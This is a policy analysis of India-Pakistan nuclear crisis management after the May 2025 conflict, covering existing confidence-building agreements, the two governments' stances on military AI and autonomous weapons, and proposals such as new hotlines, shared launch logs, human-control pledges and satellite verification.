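Diplomacy worked because both sides paused between rounds of attacks. More than three hours passed between the first unanswered call and the first conversation, and 18 hours between Vance's call and the ceasefire agreement. A Shaheen missile can reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, which is too little time for a mediator to act.

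In May 2025 many of the heaviest attacks came at night, which left officials much of the day to talk. A future crisis may not have such pauses. AI-assisted planning of the kind American forces used against Iran in 2026 could keep new strikes ready around the clock. Even a much smaller campaign planned this way could leave a government less time to find out what happened, consult its allies and reply.

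The two governments also lost time for political reasons. Pakistan had named its intelligence chief as national security adviser before the fighting, which gave India's adviser, Ajit Doval, a counterpart, but Pakistan's military later said the two had not spoken directly. According to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), Chauhan said India wanted to achieve its military objectives first and had planned more waves of strikes. The four-hour delay on 10 May therefore looks at least partly deliberate, and better telephone links would not have shortened it.

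### Existing agreements

According to NTI, an American nuclear security group, India and Pakistan promised in the 1999 Lahore Declaration to take immediate steps to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Progress has been slow. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* counts four nuclear confidence-building measures in 40 years, and none between 2007 and 2024.

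| Agreement | What it covers | March 2022 accident | May 2025 conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking nuclear facilities (signed 1988) | Sites on lists that the two governments exchange every January | Not tested | No confirmed deliberate attack on a listed site |
| Notice of ballistic missile tests (2005) | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Did not apply to a cruise missile or an accident | Did not apply to missiles fired in combat |
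| Notice of nuclear accidents (2007) | Accidents involving nuclear weapons | Did not apply to an unarmed missile | No known use |
| Hotline between directors of military operations | Any urgent military matter | Pakistani officials said India did not use it | Used to agree the ceasefire |

The ban on attacking nuclear facilities has lasted longest. The two governments exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities for the 35th consecutive year on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after bombing each other's bases, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Some of McClafferty's interviewees credit the ban with keeping the 2025 fighting below the nuclear threshold. They may overstate its effect, because neither government had much to gain from scattering radioactive material near its own border. Stanley Center's *Through the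 Sands of Time* (2024) finds that the interests behind the agreement matter more than its text.

The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material, but not air bases that house nuclear-capable aircraft. India could therefore strike Nur Khan without breaking the agreement. It also forbids only actions aimed at causing damage, so the stray munition that Chauhan thinks may have hit the Kirana Hills would probably not breach it. The lists of covered sites are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Kirana Hills site is on them.

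The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* (India's Ministry of External Affairs) applies to surface-to-surface ballistic missiles fired from land or sea. It excludes cruise and surface-to-air missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact*. A Pakistani official said at the time that India had refused to include cruise missiles, according to DefenceTalk's *'Indian insistence kept cruise missiles out'* (2005). Under the agreement, a government must give at least three days' notice before the start of a five-day launch window. The launch site and the whole flight path must stay at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control, and the planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometres away.

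Pakistan tested a short-range ballistic missile, the Abdali, on 3 May 2025, four days before the fighting began. The accord requires notice of such tests but keeps the notices confidential, so the public usually cannot check whether a government has complied.

The accidents accord applies even more narrowly. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires immediate notice of a nuclear-weapon accident that could spread radiation across the border or create a risk of nuclear war. It also requires each side to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. India's two-day silence after the BrahMos accident went against the spirit of this, but the missile carried no nuclear weapon. The accord also may not have been in force at the time. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension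 in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announced an extension only until 2022. If the extension ran from the anniversary of signing, it expired about two weeks before the accident, and it is unclear whether the governments renewed it.

The accidents accord names two hotlines for urgent messages, one between the foreign secretaries and the other between the directors of military operations. In August 2005, the two countries agreed to set up the foreign secretaries' line and upgrade the military one, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005). Clary's hour-by-hour account of 10 May does not mention the foreign secretaries' line. McClafferty's interviewees said the military line stayed in use throughout the conflict, unlike in some earlier crises, when each side feared the other would use it to deceive. But the directors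 could negotiate a ceasefire only after their political leaders had decided they wanted one.

Another agreement, from 1991, requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major military exercises and requires the two countries' warships to stay at least three nautical miles apart. Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026) reports that India accused a Pakistani ship of breaking the distance rule in September 2026, when the ship collided with an Indian warship in the Arabian Sea. The rule gave India grounds for a diplomatic protest.

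### Where the two governments stand on military AI

None of the agreements above mentions AI or autonomous weapons. India and Pakistan also disagree about whether a new treaty should.

Pakistan called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2013, before any other country, and has since argued for a legally binding treaty. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and dual-capable cruise missiles against another during the May conflict. This diplomacy serves Pakistan's interests, because it is the weaker conventional power and has more to lose from an AI arms race with India. Pakistan is nevertheless buying drones and building its own military AI.

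India considers a binding treaty on autonomous weapons premature. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, which passed with 152 votes, including Pakistan's. India abstained on a similar resolution a year later. It prefers to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group on autonomous weapons was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any member, including India, can block a new treaty there.

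At the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, Pakistan endorsed the final document, which called for humans to remain in control of nuclear use, but India did not. India has generally been wary of international rules that could limit its technology before it catches up with China, so its refusal does not show that it wants machines to make nuclear decisions.

### What new agreements could change

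The simplest improvement would be to extend the accidents accord to any missile or armed drone that crosses the border by mistake. The BrahMos missile of March 2022 flew for about ten minutes, so a warning would probably have arrived after it crashed. But even a call that evening would have given Pakistan an explanation while it was putting its bases on alert. An agreement on drones would need to exclude minor incidents, since smugglers also fly drones across the border.

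The main difficulty would be trust, because a government could attack deliberately and then report an accident. General Kidwai, the adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command, already believes India did something similar in 2022. A notice would be more convincing if it came before the other side asked for it and included details they could check, such as the launch site and time.

Adding cruise missiles to the test accord would help radar crews recognise a planned test, but it would not address accidental launches. India reportedly objected to the idea in 2005, and its objection may be stronger now that the BrahMos is central to its plans for conventional war. With advance notice of every test, Pakistan would know where and when to point its sensors.

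A direct line between the two air forces could save time after an accident. The existing military hotline connects army officers, but an Indian air force unit accidentally fired the BrahMos missile in 2022, and air forces carry out many of the strikes most likely to cause alarm. An air force duty officer could confirm a stray launch without first explaining it to the army. The line would have made little difference on 10 May 2025, when India was not ready to talk.

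The two sides could also share technical logs after an accident like India's mistaken missile launch in 2022. India could provide the launcher's record of commands and warnings, and Pakistan its full radar track. In 2022 this might have settled whether the missile took off near Ambala or Sirsa, and whether the crew overrode safety warnings. But launcher logs could expose India's safeguards and wartime routes, and a radar track shows where Pakistan's coverage begins. To reveal less, the militaries could exchange only a few agreed facts. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of each log straight after an incident, which would later prove that nobody had altered the log since, though not that it was accurate when the fingerprint was made.

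A pledge that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons would be easier to agree on. The American and Chinese presidents made this commitment in November 2024, and India and Pakistan have both said something similar. A joint pledge might ease each side's fear that the other is building an automatic launch system. But neither government would let inspectors examine its nuclear command software, and giving a person two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would technically satisfy the pledge. The pledge would be stronger if it also required several people to approve a launch and ruled out launching on a computer warning alone.

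In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan's agreement on nuclear accidents has no such clause. If it did, an officer who saw a strange track or a sudden radar failure would have a formal reason to call the other side.

A full ban on interference would be much harder, because warning radars also guide conventional air defences and India would be reluctant to give up attacking them. The two governments could start with a narrower promise not to hack nuclear command networks or disable warning satellites. But a victim may struggle to prove who was responsible for an intrusion, and might have to reveal its intelligence methods to do so.

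Formal talks on any of this seem unlikely soon. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers, in April 2025. In October 2026 it invited Pakistan to a multilateral meeting in Delhi, but officials stressed that the invitation had nothing to do with bilateral relations, according to Hindustan Times' *18 months after Operation Sindoor, India invites Pakistan for SCO event* (2026). The same month, an adviser to Pakistan's National Command Authority called for restraint and for talks on Kashmir, as Dunya News' *NCA adviser says India's policies threaten strategic stability in South Asia* (2026) reports. Modi has said he will discuss only terrorism and the part of Kashmir that Pakistan holds. The two countries could avoid the dispute over what to discuss by issuing separate statements with similar wording, such as national pledges of human control, which would not require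 an agreed agenda.

### Satellite images as a check on claims

Commercial satellite images can limit some disputes without an agreement. In 2019 the Indian Air Force drew criticism for exaggerating the damage from its Balakot strike. In 2025 it published images of nine of the 11 sites it said it had hit on 10 May. Commercial images supported most of its claims about air bases, but not Pakistan's claims of major damage in India.

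The independent checks came days after the ceasefire, too late to help stop the fighting. AI could shorten that delay by comparing new images with old ones as soon as the new ones arrive. This would be most useful for checking alarming rumours, such as claims that a nuclear site has been destroyed or that missile launchers have left their garrisons. Foreign governments could then tell both sides what the images showed, much as American officials say they did to address nuclear fears in 2019.

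Accurate images could also make a crisis harder to end. Chauhan said Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its strikes had worked. Clary thinks this is possible, since most of the important conversations on 10 May happened before Pakistan could have assessed the damage properly. If clear images had reached Pakistan's leaders that morning, they might have seen that their missiles had achieved very little and ordered another attack.

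McClafferty finds that both governments claimed success so they could stop fighting without appearing to back down. She warns that such claims can trap leaders in the next crisis, because the public will expect them to do at least as well as last time. Images that discredited the claims would do less harm after the fighting than during it. Nobody can control when such images appear if private companies sell them to anyone who pays, but a mediator could give each side evidence about nuclear preparations first and leave the argument over damaged hangars until after a ceasefire.

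### Confidence in controlled escalation

Many Indian officials and analysts believe that India controlled the escalation in 2025. McClafferty's Indian interviewees generally thought the crisis ended because India had shown it was willing to escalate further than Pakistan. Chauhan has said that a key principle was to make sure India struck last, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’* (2026). The evidence partly supports this view. India hit sensitive bases, Pakistan repeatedly asked to talk, and neither side is known to have used more force than it intended.

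But only one side can strike last, so a plan to do so works only if the other side accepts it. Pakistan may have accepted it in 2025 because it wrongly thought its final attack had succeeded. The Pakistani military has since threatened to hit "the farthest reaches of the Indian territory". If Pakistan enters the next crisis also determined to strike last, each side's intended final strike will give the other a reason to strike again.

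*Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (Threlkeld, 2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, argues that success has made both militaries overconfident. Each has spent the past year preparing to strike faster, farther and in greater volume, and increasingly believes it can do so without risking nuclear war. Threlkeld accepts that precision weapons may make deliberate nuclear use less likely than a ground invasion would. She is more worried about inadvertent escalation, as new weapons hit new kinds of targets and neither side knows how the other will react. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) quotes her as expecting "deeper strikes, shorter timelines, and new domains".

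Threlkeld's title overstates her evidence. She acknowledges both countries have usually handled crises cautiously, and India's decision not to strike after the Delhi car explosion of November 2025 suggests this caution has survived. But her argument about confidence is strong, because surviving one crisis reveals little about how much further either side could safely go. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* compares escalation to walking down a slope in thick fog, where the only way to find out how steep it gets is to take another step.

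American mediation may also be less effective in the next crisis. Trump's repeated claims to have ended the war have annoyed India, which could make it slower to take a call from Washington. Pakistan has grown closer to the United States and hosted talks between Washington and Tehran in April 2026, as Al Majalla's *Are India and Pakistan heading for renewed war?* reports. Those closer ties give Washington better access to Pakistan's generals but make it look less neutral to India. Threlkeld recommends that the United States and its partners rehearse rapid decisions and support quiet talks between New Delhi and Islamabad. Quiet talks would suit India, which objects to public mediation, and officials who already knew each other might answer each other's calls sooner.
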